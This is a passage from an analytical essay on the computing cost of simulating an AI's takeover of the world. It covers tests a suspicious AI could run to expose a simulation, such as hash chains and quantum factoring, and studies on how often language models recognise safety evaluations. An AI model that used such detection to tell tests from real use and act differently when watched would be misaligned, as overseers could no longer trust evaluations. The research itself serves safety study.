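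A simulator that runs every step of a mind can still save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), Williams proved that a computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine can be simulated in this way with only about √(t log t) units of memory. For 50 years, the best known figure had been about t/log t.

Williams divides the computation into blocks of consecutive steps. To compute one block, the simulating machine needs the results of only a few earlier blocks, each of which depends on a few before it. These dependencies form a tree with the final answer at its root. Williams evaluates the tree using a method by James Cook and Ian Mertz that reuses the same memory at every level, whereas an ordinary method would store partial results at each level.

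For an AI that performs 3 × 10^29 operations, the formula gives about 5 × 10^15 bits of memory, or less than a petabyte, if we ignore constant factors. If the AI ran on ten million chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, it would have about 1,500 times that much memory.

But the saving requires far too many operations. Williams notes that the time needed for each block grows exponentially with its length. At this scale, the number of operations would have something like a quadrillion digits. No one knows how to extend the method to all computers that can jump to any address in their memory, although it does work when the order of reads and writes can be calculated in advance, which may be true of much of the arithmetic in a neural network.

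*Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) gives a method that needs less free memory than Williams's, because it borrows memory that already holds other data. A simulator that needs to limit its operations would still do better to give the AI's simulation about as much memory as the AI believes it has, and it can reuse that memory for another history afterwards.

### Tests that use the AI's own computers

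An AI that suspected it was in a simulation might try to force the simulator to do a lot of computation, for example by calculating a long chain of hashes. A hash function scrambles any input into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a general way to find the output except by doing the calculation. The AI hashes a starting value, hashes the result, and continues for trillions of steps. As far as anyone knows, neither the AI nor the simulator can skip ahead.

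The simulator could make up the values instead of computing them, but the AI could detect this by storing a value at regular intervals and later recomputing randomly chosen stretches. If the simulator had made up half of the stretches, ten random checks would have a 99.9 percent chance of exposing it, unless the simulator altered the AI's records or thoughts.

*Simulation Inferences* proposes other ways to waste a simulator's computing power. People could search for counterexamples to unsolved conjectures, or run every possible program by giving each a few steps in turn and adding new ones as they go. They could also nest simulated processors several layers deep, which would make it hard for the simulator to see what the calculation was for and find a shortcut.

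None of these tests can make the simulator perform many more operations than the AI performs. They run on the AI's own computers, and the simulator already has to supply the computation for everything those computers do. If the AI is using its chips at full capacity, a chain of hashes takes the simulator no more computation than the useful work the chips would otherwise have done. The tests do prevent the simulator from using shortcuts it might have found for repetitive or inefficient work.

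### Tests that use a physical device

To demand more computation than that from a simulator, the AI needs something other than its own computers to do the work. It has to find a problem that a physical device can solve quickly but ordinary computers can solve only very slowly, and whose answer is easy to check. It can then build the device, give it such a problem and check the result. A simulator with only ordinary computers might then need far more operations to supply the answer than the AI could ever perform itself.

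Factoring large numbers on a quantum computer is the clearest example. Quantum computers use particles that can be in combinations of several states, and a large enough one could use Shor's algorithm to factor numbers that ordinary computers can't factor in practice. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors of an 896-bit number on one short web page, and any laptop can confirm them almost instantly.

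Finding those factors took much longer. Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). It was the second record in 16 days, but Ivezic (2026) judges in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that ordinary computers still cannot factor the 2,048-bit numbers in common use. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring a number of that size is about 35 billion times harder.

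If each GPU performs 10^15 operations a second, Weis's run took about 10^24 operations. The table below scales this up with the formula for the number field sieve, the best publicly known method for ordinary computers. It compares an AI that performs 10^22 operations a second with a planet-sized computer that performs 10^42, Bostrom's estimate.

| Size of number | Time for the AI's own computers | Time for a planet-sized computer |
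|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | about 100 seconds | about 10^-18 seconds |
| 2,048 bits | about 100,000 years | about 30 billionths of a second |
| 4,096 bits | about 10^17 years | about 8 hours |
| 8,192 bits | about 4 × 10^32 years | about 4 trillion years |

A simulator with no quantum computers could therefore fake the factoring of a 2,048-bit number with very little computation, although the AI would need at least 100,000 years to find the factors on its own chips. Faking the factoring of an 8,192-bit number would be very hard for the simulator, whereas a real quantum computer would need only moderately more time than it would for 2,048 bits.

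The AI should use a number whose factors nobody has ever known, such as a long string of digits produced by a hash function. If it made the number by multiplying two primes, a simulator that recorded its thoughts would already have the factors. The published challenge numbers have a similar weakness, because somebody in the simulated past chose their primes and the simulator may have kept them.

It would also have to build the quantum computer. *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the largest number anyone has factored by running Shor's algorithm on real hardware, and cites a 2025 estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take somewhat less than a million error-prone quantum bits. An AI that had taken over the world might build such a machine fairly soon, perhaps to design materials, without intending to test anything.

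### What a simulator with quantum computers could pass

Our descendants would live under the same physics as we do, so if the AI in the simulation could build a quantum computer, they presumably could too. When the AI ran a quantum calculation, the simulator would run the same calculation on its own quantum computer and return the result, using about as many resources as the real device would. Quantum hardware would also let the simulator reproduce experiments on molecules or magnets that are hard to simulate on ordinary computers because of quantum effects, without much more work than the real experiments would take.

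Some quantum tests are also easier for ordinary computers than physicists first thought. The Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of 'Quantum Supremacy,' Opens New Research Directions* (2026) describes how researchers at the Flatiron Institute adapted a method from the 1980s to solve a class of problems that others had claimed only quantum computers could handle. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) proves that an ordinary computer can reproduce t steps of quantum computation with slightly less than t units of memory, so memory need not be an obstacle, though the time this takes is.

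Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports a rumour that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a fast method. The rumour probably came from six Google Research papers, which prove how long the number field sieve takes but don't make it faster. But a civilization with millions of years of further mathematics may know a faster method, and the last row of the table would then greatly overstate the computation it needs.

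Other puzzles are hard to solve and easy to check, but most would not serve the AI's purpose. In a satisfiability problem, the solver has to set many true-or-false variables so that a long list of conditions all hold. Theorists recently disproved a conjecture by finding slightly faster algorithms for this than many had thought possible. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds if not thousands of results depended on that conjecture. The new algorithms would not save a simulator any computation in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type bring no gain on general problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, which is far more than the number of particles in the observable universe.

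A hard satisfiability problem would not force the simulator to out-compute the AI, because nobody knows of a physical device that solves large ones quickly. If the AI built a machine to try, the machine would probably fail in base reality too, so the simulator could let it fail.

Soares's example of a turbulent fluid has a different weakness. Tiny differences in a turbulent flow grow until they change the whole pattern, so simulating one exactly takes an enormous amount of computing. But the AI would have to do a similar amount of computing to learn what the right flow looks like, and it can't tell that a flow is wrong without knowing that. With factoring, by contrast, the AI can recognize the right answer even though it could never have found it. For the fluid, it can check that the water conserves energy and momentum, that the eddies have a normal range of sizes, and that the first moments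 of the flow obey the equations, but an approximate flow could pass all of these checks.

A fluid would be a better test if the AI could make it solve a factoring problem. But the fluid would then be a computer, and there is no sign that it would be faster than a chip.

### What a young AI costs to run

Suppose an AI uses 10^22 operations a second, which would take about ten million chips that each perform 10^15. This figure isn't measured from any existing AI, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. In a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the AI would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations. A planet-sized computer could perform about 3 × 10^12 times that many every second, enough to run the AI for three trillion years, leaving aside the people and their surroundings.

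This may overstate the simulator's capacity, because the two figures may not count the same kind of operation. An arithmetic operation on a chip involves many smaller logical steps, and Bostrom's estimate may refer to something closer to those. Suppose each of the AI's operations takes 1,000 of the simulator's, and Hennie and Stearns's method adds its hundredfold overhead. The planet-sized computer could still run about 30 million AI-years each second.

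The simulation would still require very little computation if the AI took decades to bind itself. Even with both penalties, the planet-sized computer would need about three millionths of a second to simulate a century of the AI's thinking. So while the AI is young, the simulator must perform more operations than the mind it simulates, but the extra operations add almost nothing to the total.

### When the AI turns its planet into a computer

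After a takeover, the AI may seize the world's chips, build factories to make more, and eventually take the planet apart to build a planet-sized computer. Going from 10^22 operations a second to 10^42 would take about 66 doublings. That would take 66 years at one doubling a year, or about five and a half years at one a month.

With steady doubling, about half of all the operations occur in the most recent doubling. A simulator that stopped ten doublings before the AI had converted its planet would need only about a thousandth as much computation as one that continued to the end. This is one reason the early-commitment rule has such a large effect on the computation required.

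Once the simulated AI has converted its planet into a computer, simulating one history fully occupies a real planet-sized computer. The simulator then gets one AI-year per year of computing, instead of trillions of AI-years per second, and overhead now matters. If the simulator needed a hundred operations for each one the AI performs, one history would take up a hundred planets. Running the AI more slowly would let the simulator use fewer planets at a time, but each would be busy for longer, so the total amount of computing would stay the same.

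Better hardware could restore some of the simulator's advantage. *Simulation Inferences* points out that Bostrom's figure assumes only designs that engineers have already proposed. It also cites Seth Lloyd's calculation that physics limits a one-kilogram computer to about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Nobody expects to build that machine, but a civilization that came even partway to it could simulate a converted planet using much less than a planet's mass. The advantage would last until the AI invented similar hardware and the simulator had to reproduce that as well.

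Simulating even an AI that has converted a planet into computers need not take much computing if the simulator soon stops the run. As before, suppose a planet-sized computer lasts ten billion years. The ten planets in Matolcsi's example reward could then supply 100 billion planet-years of computing. If the simulation adds no overhead, an AI with one converted planet would have to run for 100 billion years to use that much. An AI with a million converted planets would use it in 100,000 years, and one with a galaxy of 100 billion converted planets would use it in one year.

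An AI that stays on its own planet can force the simulator to do computing on that scale much sooner only if it can demand answers that the simulator's machines are badly suited to finding. For example, a simulator with no quantum computers and no better method would need about 40 times as much computing to solve the 8,192-bit factoring problem as the ten planets could do in their lifetime.

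## How much of the world can be left out

A young AI's thinking takes very little computing, but the AI also needs a world to take over, and the computing for that world depends on how much of it the simulator computes. The simulator could track all the matter in the Earth, run every human brain and roughly sketch the surroundings, replace the people with imitations that need less computing, or produce only the readings that reach the AI's sensors. Estimates for one simulated year range from about 10^90 operations down to less than 10^30.

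### The Earth in fine detail

The largest figures come from *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025), which estimates what it would take to simulate our world from inside a universe with the same physics. Vazza starts from the Bekenstein bound, the most information that a region of a given size and mass can hold. For the Earth this is 9.8 × 10^74 bits, which he treats as a description down to the Planck length of 1.6 × 10^-33 centimetres, far below anything physicists can measure. Erasing a bit gives off a minimum amount of heat, which is lower in a colder computer. Even at the temperature of empty space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, processing the description once would take between 2.5 × 10^52 and 3 × 10^52 joules. That is roughly the energy in the mass of a globular cluster of stars, and the simulator would need about as much again for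 every time step.

Vazza then asks how coarse the simulation could be without contradicting what people have measured. More energetic particles have shorter wavelengths and so probe finer scales. Detectors have picked up neutrinos of about 10^17 electronvolts, which can pass right through the planet, so he requires a resolution of 1.2 × 10^-21 centimetres everywhere inside it. The description shrinks to 1.65 × 10^51 bits, and handling it once takes 4.3 × 10^28 joules, about what the Sun gives off in two minutes. But light crosses that tiny distance in 4 × 10^-32 seconds, so one simulated second needs about 2.4 × 10^31 steps. Vazza imagines running them on a black hole with the mass of an asteroid, the fastest computer that physics allows for that amount of memory. One simulated second would take it between 1.3 million and 95 million years. (The paper gives the lower figure as 14 million,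 but its own number of seconds comes to 1.3 million.)

The AI inside would never notice this slowness, which Vazza treats as decisive. The decisive obstacle is the total amount of work. At one operation per bit per step, a simulated year takes about 10^90 operations, which would take a planet-sized computer 4 × 10^40 years. At Vazza's minimum energy per step, each simulated second would use up the mass of four or five Milky Ways. He also tries a much longer time step of 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. A year then takes about 5 × 10^78 operations. Both totals far exceed 10^59 operations, the point at which a real planet under a false sky becomes cheaper.

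Simulating every atom is a less extreme standard, but it hardly helps. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms, and molecular simulations typically advance about a millionth of a billionth of a second per step. Even at one operation per atom per step, simulating a year would take about 3 × 10^72 operations. The simulator has to leave out nearly all of the planet's matter.

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, had already proposed that a simulator could skip the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, compress distant stars into simple descriptions, and fill in small details only where somebody examined them. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, therefore says that critiques like Vazza's miss the point. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper, and one of them followed it with a blog post, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation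 Hypothesis*. According to the post, Vazza briefly considers simulating only people's experience, but asserts without argument that keeping their experiences consistent would "quickly escalate" to planetary scale once they did experiments. In April 2026 Vazza, posting on Mastodon as franco_vazza (2026), stood by his paper and said he had tested only the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

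The neutrino example is a good argument for Bostrom's side. Most neutrinos pass through the planet without touching anything, and people see only the flashes a detector records when one hits something in or near it. The simulator could choose the time, direction and energy of each flash at random, at the rates physics predicts, without simulating the rock the neutrinos pass through. In a footnote, Vazza allows that a simulator could give astronomers fake data about the sky using modest extra resources, but he doesn't explain why it couldn't fake the neutrino data too.

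Vazza's worry has more force where microscopic events add up to a large result that somebody can check. Bostrom accepts this, and his main example is a computer. Users can often verify a computer's output independently, so Bostrom expects the simulator to track computers continuously, down to their individual logic elements.

### Every human brain and a rough world

If the simulator leaves out most of the physics, Bostrom expects brains to take most of the remaining computation. He estimates the total for all of human history by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second for each brain. He gives the result as 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The product is actually about 10^34 to 10^37, but he says an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter much to his argument. A planet-sized computer could perform even the higher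 total in about 15 millionths of a second.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) examines the figure for a single brain more closely, drawing on conversations with more than 30 experts. The main estimate starts from about 10^11 neurons joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that matching a brain takes more than 10^21 at under 10 percent.

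In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith gives reasons the range could be too low or too high. One detailed model of how neurons behave might imply 10^21 operations a second for a whole brain. But neurons are noisy and duplicate one another's work, so modelling each one separately may be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

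For one year of the present population, the sum is:

8 × 10^9 people × 10^15 operations a second × 3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^32 operations

A planet-sized computer could simulate a year of eight billion brains in about a quarter of a nanosecond, using Carlsmith's figures for what it takes to perform a brain's tasks. Copying a brain's biology faithfully might take far more computation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) calls the hardware requirements radically uncertain and cites an older range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. But even at 10^30 per brain, the simulation would take less than three days.

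The people's surroundings add little computation at this level. Bostrom estimates that a person's senses can take in at most about 10^8 bits a second. If the simulator spent 100,000 operations to produce each bit, the sights and sounds would need a hundredth as much computing as the brain that received them.

Simulating the people takes about 800 times as much computing as simulating a young AI that performs 10^22 operations a second. Once the simulator has dropped the fine physics, the largest remaining saving therefore comes from imitating people with less computing. This is true only while the AI is young, because after about ten doublings of its computing power, it would use as much as all the people together. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that simulated machines might eventually take more computing than simulated nervous systems.

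### Filling in detail when someone looks

Video games already avoid computing most of their worlds. Bostrom points out that they typically draw only what a player can see, and that some invent the landscape as the player reaches it. A simulator could treat a mountain the same way. It would store the mountain's shape, rock types and temperature, and when a geologist broke off a piece, it would make up grains and crystals that fit that description. It would then have to record those details, or be able to regenerate them exactly, in case the geologist came back. Because the simulator also runs the observers' minds, it can detect where they are about to look and prepare the detail in advance.

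A simulation that leaves out tiny disturbances in the air will eventually produce different storms from one that includes them. This would ruin a weather forecast, but a simulated takeover only needs storms that could have happened.

Simulating a laboratory takes more computation, especially if the laboratory is an AI's. One cubic millimetre of solid matter contains about 5 × 10^19 atoms. If the simulator followed each atom at one operation per step, a single second would take about 5 × 10^34 operations, or 200 times as many as all the people require in a year. A planet-sized computer could follow about 20 litres of matter this way in real time. Realistic models need many operations per atom, and quantum effects can need many more on ordinary computers, so the true volume would be much smaller. But an experimenter sees only an instrument's output, such as an image or a measured strength.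 If the simulator can calculate that output with less computation, it doesn't have to follow the atoms.

The simulator can also reuse work. Programs like Hashlife exploit exact repetition, which is rare in nature, but the simulator could make two grains of salt from the same template and nobody could tell. Different takeover histories can share whatever their inhabitants can't affect. Once the simulator has worked out the distant galaxies and a convincing interior for the Earth, it can use them in every history that takes place on the same planet.

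If a mistake occurs, Bostrom suggests that the simulator could edit the brains of everyone who noticed it, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene without it. Going back takes little extra computing if the simulator saves copies often. With a copy saved every hour and one mistake a day, reruns would add at most about 4 percent. Rerunning also avoids the need to alter the AI's thoughts or find every log and backup that recorded the mistake, provided that the simulator catches the mistake soon.

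### People imitated by cheaper models

Researchers already simulate populations without simulating brains. They give a language model a description of a person and ask it what that person would do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentSociety, which places more than 10,000 such agents in a simulated city where they travel, work and shop, and OASIS, which supports up to a million. OASIS reduces computation by leaving some agents inactive at any given time and by deciding some actions without calling the model. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) scales to a billion agents, partly by training small models to stand in for a large one.

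Adjusting the agents in the city simulator *CityReal* (2026) to match a real population cost only about $248, and later runs can reuse that work. The daily cost then grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, so simulating a larger population doesn't make each agent much cheaper.

By a rough calculation, imitating eight billion people with language models might take about 5 × 10^29 operations a year, which is close to what the young AI uses. A model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training, does about 2 × 10^11 operations for each word or piece of a word it produces. At ten pieces a second, day and night, each imitated person would need 2 × 10^12 operations a second, or one five-hundredth of Carlsmith's figure for a brain. If a model a hundred times smaller were good enough, and each imitation ran only a tenth of the time, the total would fall to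 about 5 × 10^26 a year.

But the tests that existing systems pass are much easier than simulating a takeover history. OASIS reproduces group behaviour such as herding, polarization and the spread of rumours. The billion-agent study simulated trust games and the spread of opinions through a network. A model can reproduce these group patterns even if its individual people are shallow or inconsistent. In a takeover history, particular engineers have to invent a powerful AI, and particular officials have to respond when it turns on them.

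The final gains in accuracy may also be the most expensive. *Simulation Inferences* compares two emulators of the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s games console. An early one ran on a 25-megahertz processor but was somewhat inaccurate and needed modified games. A much more accurate one needs 1,600 megahertz, or 64 times the speed. If imitating people more accurately required a similar increase, it would cancel most of the saving from the larger language model.

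*Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* suggests that experience may take little computation to produce, since by one estimate people take in and act on only about 10 bits of information a second. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a few bits can take an enormous amount of calculation to produce, as a good chess move can.

The simulator could mix the two methods. *Our Reality*, a 2025 forum post, supposes that an AI simulates societies like ours to learn which rival AIs it may meet. One commenter thinks such an AI might simulate only the key decision-makers in full, and guesses that a full brain needs only 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second. At Carlsmith's higher figure of 10^15, a million fully simulated people would need 3 × 10^28 operations a year, about a tenth of what the young AI uses. They could include everyone who works on AI or holds high office.

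However, the people who matter can change suddenly. If the AI takes an interest in a shopkeeper who has so far been only a simple imitation of a person, the simulator has to replace the imitation with a full mind that remembers everything the shopkeeper has said and done. Bostrom, who calls such imitations "shadow-people", says it isn't clear how much less computing power they would need than real people.

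### Only what reaches the AI

At the lowest level of detail, the simulator produces the images, sounds and messages that reach the AI, and models only as much of the world behind them as it needs to keep them consistent. Bostrom expects simulators to do something similar for people, using generative AI to turn a crude model of each person's surroundings into convincing impressions.

Whether this saves anything depends on how many observers there are. One contributor to an old forum discussion compared giving each person a separate world with having everyone share one. If a person sees about 100 square kilometres up close in a lifetime, five billion separate worlds would contain 5 × 10^11 square kilometres of detailed surface. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^8 square kilometres, so separate worlds would need about 1,000 times as much detail as a shared one. The estimate covers storing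 and generating scenery, not running minds. Another contributor objected that only places someone is currently examining need full detail.

By the same reasoning, a simulator that had to convince one person would need to simulate only 100 square kilometres, or a five-millionth of the planet's surface. A takeover history also has only one observer who matters, the AI, but it is much more demanding than a person because after a takeover it may control satellites, phones and cameras everywhere. A daily colour image of the whole Earth at ten-centimetre resolution would come to about 10^13 bits a second. Ten billion cameras sending 10^7 bits a second each would produce 10^17 in total.

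The AI's computing power limits how closely it can examine all this. If it used all of its 10^22 operations a second to study the cameras' output, it could use 100,000 operations on each bit. A simulator that used the same number to produce each bit would need about 3 × 10^29 operations a year, as many as the AI itself. The simulator could also leave a recording blank until the AI opened it. Some things are much harder to produce than to check, as the factoring tests showed, but that isn't true of most of what a camera records.

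The table compares the four levels for one simulated year. It excludes the AI's own thinking, which adds 3 × 10^29 operations at each level.

| What the simulator computes | Operations for one year | Time on a planet-sized computer |
|---|---|---|
| All the Earth's matter, at Vazza's coarser resolution | about 10^90 | about 4 × 10^40 years |
| Every human brain, with rough surroundings | about 2.4 × 10^32 | about 0.24 nanoseconds |
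| Imitated people, using a large language model | about 5 × 10^29 | about half a trillionth of a second |
| Only what reaches the AI's sensors | about 3 × 10^29 | about a third of a trillionth of a second |

The option in the last row saves less computing than it appears to. When a camera shows a minister giving a speech, something has to decide what the minister says, so the simulator still needs imitations or full minds for everyone the AI watches closely. The total also can't fall below the computing needed for the AI's own thinking. Going from simulating every brain to simulating only sensor readings would reduce the computing by a factor of about 400, whereas leaving out the fine physics reduces it by a factor of more than 10^57. So if the brain estimates are roughly right and imitations seem too risky, a simulator could run everybody in full and still use very little computing for each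 history.

### Starting late

The calculations so far cover one year, but the simulated world also needs a past. If the simulator starts a few years before the takeover, people will remember childhoods that it never computed, and there will be photographs, law reports, tree rings and graves left by events that never took place. The AI will also have learned from a huge body of writing about those events, and all of this evidence has to be consistent.

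Inventing the past takes the fewest operations, if the simulator can do it well. Bostrom mentions that simulators could skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of the sort of experiences they would have had. *Simulation Inferences* cites estimates of a person's memory that range from a few hundred megabytes to about 10^13 bits. At the upper estimate, the memories of eight billion people would total about 10^23 bits, which a planet-sized computer could write almost instantly.

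The memories are hard to make consistent. Two sisters should remember the same holiday, differing only as real sisters would, and their memories should match the hotel's records, the weather reports and the scar on one sister's knee. One way to get all this right is to simulate the holiday after all. The simulator can limit the work by deciding the broad course of history first and adding detail only when somebody opens an archive or digs up a field. Each new detail has to fit everything already in place, which gets harder as the AI reads more of the archives.

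A simulator could avoid inventing much of the world by copying it from archives. If its own civilization came through the same period, it may have kept books, films, maps, genomes and perhaps scans of people's brains, which are already consistent with one another because they come from a real past. But nobody recorded what most people remembered, and the memories of anyone who died before brain scanning existed are lost. The simulator would have to guess the missing parts and check its guesses against the records. A civilization on another planet would have no archives of our world. Even our descendants could copy only their own past, and a real takeover may happen in a society with a different history.

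The remaining option is to run the past in full. At 10^15 operations a second for each brain, simulating all of human history, as Bostrom estimates its extent, takes about 1.5 × 10^35 operations, only about 600 times as many as one present-day year. A planet-sized computer could do it in less than a millionth of a second. Small differences at the start would lead to different peoples, languages and wars, so the resulting history would not be ours. It would still be consistent, because everyone would remember things that had happened to them, and it might well lead to a society that builds an AI.

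The first people would still need a past, with fossils, coal seams and related species. If animal nervous systems have together performed about 10^25 operations a second for a billion years, simulating evolution would add about 3 × 10^41 operations. This would take the planet-sized computer about a third of a second, not counting the animals' surroundings. The figure for animals is a guess, but even if it were a million times too low, the run would take less than four days.

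Many simulated histories can share one past. In the comments on *Our Reality*, one reader suggests that a simulator would save the simulation at moments when events could easily go either way and start many runs from there. A thousand takeover histories of five years each, with every brain run in full, would need about 1.2 × 10^36 operations. One shared human past would add only about an eighth to that. But these histories would resemble one another more than histories with separate pasts, so they might match fewer of the real AIs that the simulator wants to influence.

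A simulator could also begin within living memory, say 80 years before the takeover. With an average population of five billion, those years would take about 1.2 × 10^34 operations, about 50 times as many as a present-day year. The adults alive at the start would need invented memories, but nearly all of them would be dead by the time the AI arrived, and almost everyone alive at that point would have lived through what they remembered. The simulator would still have to invent older documents, ruins and fossils.

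Besides using computing power, simulating the full human past would require the simulator to maintain afterlives for about 100 billion people. Even at one planet per billion people, those afterlives would take 100 planets, ten times Matolcsi's example reward for an AI. Unless many histories shared that past, the simulator would have a strong reason to invent most of it rather than simulate it, however little computing it took to run.

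## Whether a simulated AI would notice the shortcuts

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would notice that its world is simulated, so the evidence is indirect. Physicists have worked out what traces certain kinds of simulation would leave, and AI developers have measured how often their models can tell a test from ordinary use.

### Looking for a grid

Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, start from the way physicists already simulate tiny pieces of the universe. To calculate how the strong nuclear force behaves, physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points and compute the fields only at those points. The regions they simulated at the time were a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10^-15 metres, roughly the size of a proton). The computing required grows with the sixth power of the grid's fineness,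 so halving the spacing takes 64 times as much. Someone simulating a whole universe would therefore be tempted to use the coarsest grid that nobody inside would notice.

A cubic grid has preferred directions, so a particle travelling along one of its axes has a slightly different energy from one travelling diagonally with the same momentum. The difference is negligible for most particles, but it grows as a particle's wavelength shrinks towards the grid spacing. The grid also sets a maximum energy, which is higher for a finer grid. Cosmic rays are the most energetic particles anyone has detected, so they are the best place to look for either effect.

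Ordinary physics already limits the energy of cosmic rays. Above a certain energy, protons crossing space lose energy by colliding with microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang. Beane and colleagues put this cutoff at about 6 × 10^20 electronvolts, whereas a review, *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), puts it at about 5 × 10^19. Observers see the number of cosmic rays fall off at very high energies. A coarse grid would have cut them off at a lower energy, so Beane and colleagues conclude that the spacing can be at most about 10^-12 femtometres. The review's lower cutoff would loosen this bound by a factor of a few. Their other tests, which use precise measurements of electrons and muons, give bounds hundreds or thousands of times weaker.

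If the grid itself caused the cutoff, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive unevenly across the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. With a finer grid, the ordinary cutoff would hide this pattern.

Beane and colleagues calculate the bound for a simulator that uses the simplest known method, without the corrections that physicists now add routinely. They think that only the earliest simulations of a universe would be so crude. Corrections would hide most signs of the grid, though a finite grid would always leave some limit on energy. Finding a grid wouldn't prove that anyone was simulating us, since some physicists have proposed that space itself is a network of points.

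The test also targets a kind of simulation that would require far too much computation for takeover histories. A uniform grid with a spacing of 10^-12 femtometres would have about 10^102 points inside the Earth. One operation per point per step would come to about 10^145 operations a year, 10^55 times as many as Vazza's coarser estimate. A simulator trying to save computation would invent the cosmic-ray detections without running a grid, just as it could invent the neutrino flashes. An AI could catch it only by noticing that the invented detections had the wrong statistics.

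### A quantum obstacle to one method

Many quantum systems are hard to simulate on ordinary computers, so they might seem to offer a better test. Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017) examine one of the main techniques, quantum Monte Carlo, in *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem*. The technique rewrites a quantum system as a large set of possible configurations, gives each one a weight, and samples them at random, choosing those with larger weights more often.

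Sampling works well when no weight is negative, because the weights then behave like probabilities. In some systems, many weights are negative or complex numbers. Their contributions largely cancel, so the number of samples needed for an accurate answer can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Physicists call this the sign problem, and they can sometimes remove it by describing the system differently.

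Ringel and Kovrizhin argue that no local change of description can make every weight positive for certain systems, including some that show the fractional quantum Hall effect, which appears in thin layers of material in a strong magnetic field. In these systems, disturbances travel around the edge in one direction only, but if every weight were positive, each disturbance would need a partner on the same edge travelling the other way.

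The argument does not rule out that a computer is simulating our world. It covers only local versions of quantum Monte Carlo, and Ringel and Kovrizhin expressly set non-local methods aside. A simulator with quantum computers would not need the method at all. It could also satisfy an experimenter without following every particle in the layer. One of the properties in question, the layer's sideways heat conduction, takes fixed values, so the simulator could look up the right value and add realistic noise.

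Each test of this kind can detect only the traces of a particular shortcut, and relies on the assumption that the simulator's computers and physics resemble ours. An AI that found no grid and no anomalies in quantum experiments could rule out a few clumsy simulators but would know little about the rest.

### How well AI models recognize tests

The experiments with AI models at least test whether a model can tell a staged situation from a real one. Developers run them because a model that recognizes a safety test may behave differently than it would with real users.

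In an early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI used tools to carry out a task. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

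Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three big companies beat its predecessors. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on how the researchers phrase the question and which AI took part in the real conversations. Every judge, for instance, rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike.

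IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank report, cites 2026 results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 percent of evaluations, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3 percent of interactions, so counting such remarks can badly underestimate how often a model recognizes a test. This weakens an otherwise encouraging result in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam remarked on being tested about as often in tests as it did with ordinary users, except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. Its developers warn that silence doesn't show that the model failed to notice.

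The highest recognition rates come from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts as tests or real conversations. It correctly labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, and wrongly labelled 5.38 percent of real conversations as tests.

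### What gave the tests away

Models often recognized tests from obvious cues. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 relied largely on format to recognize tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) also lists memory as a cue, since a model may have seen a well-known test in its training data.

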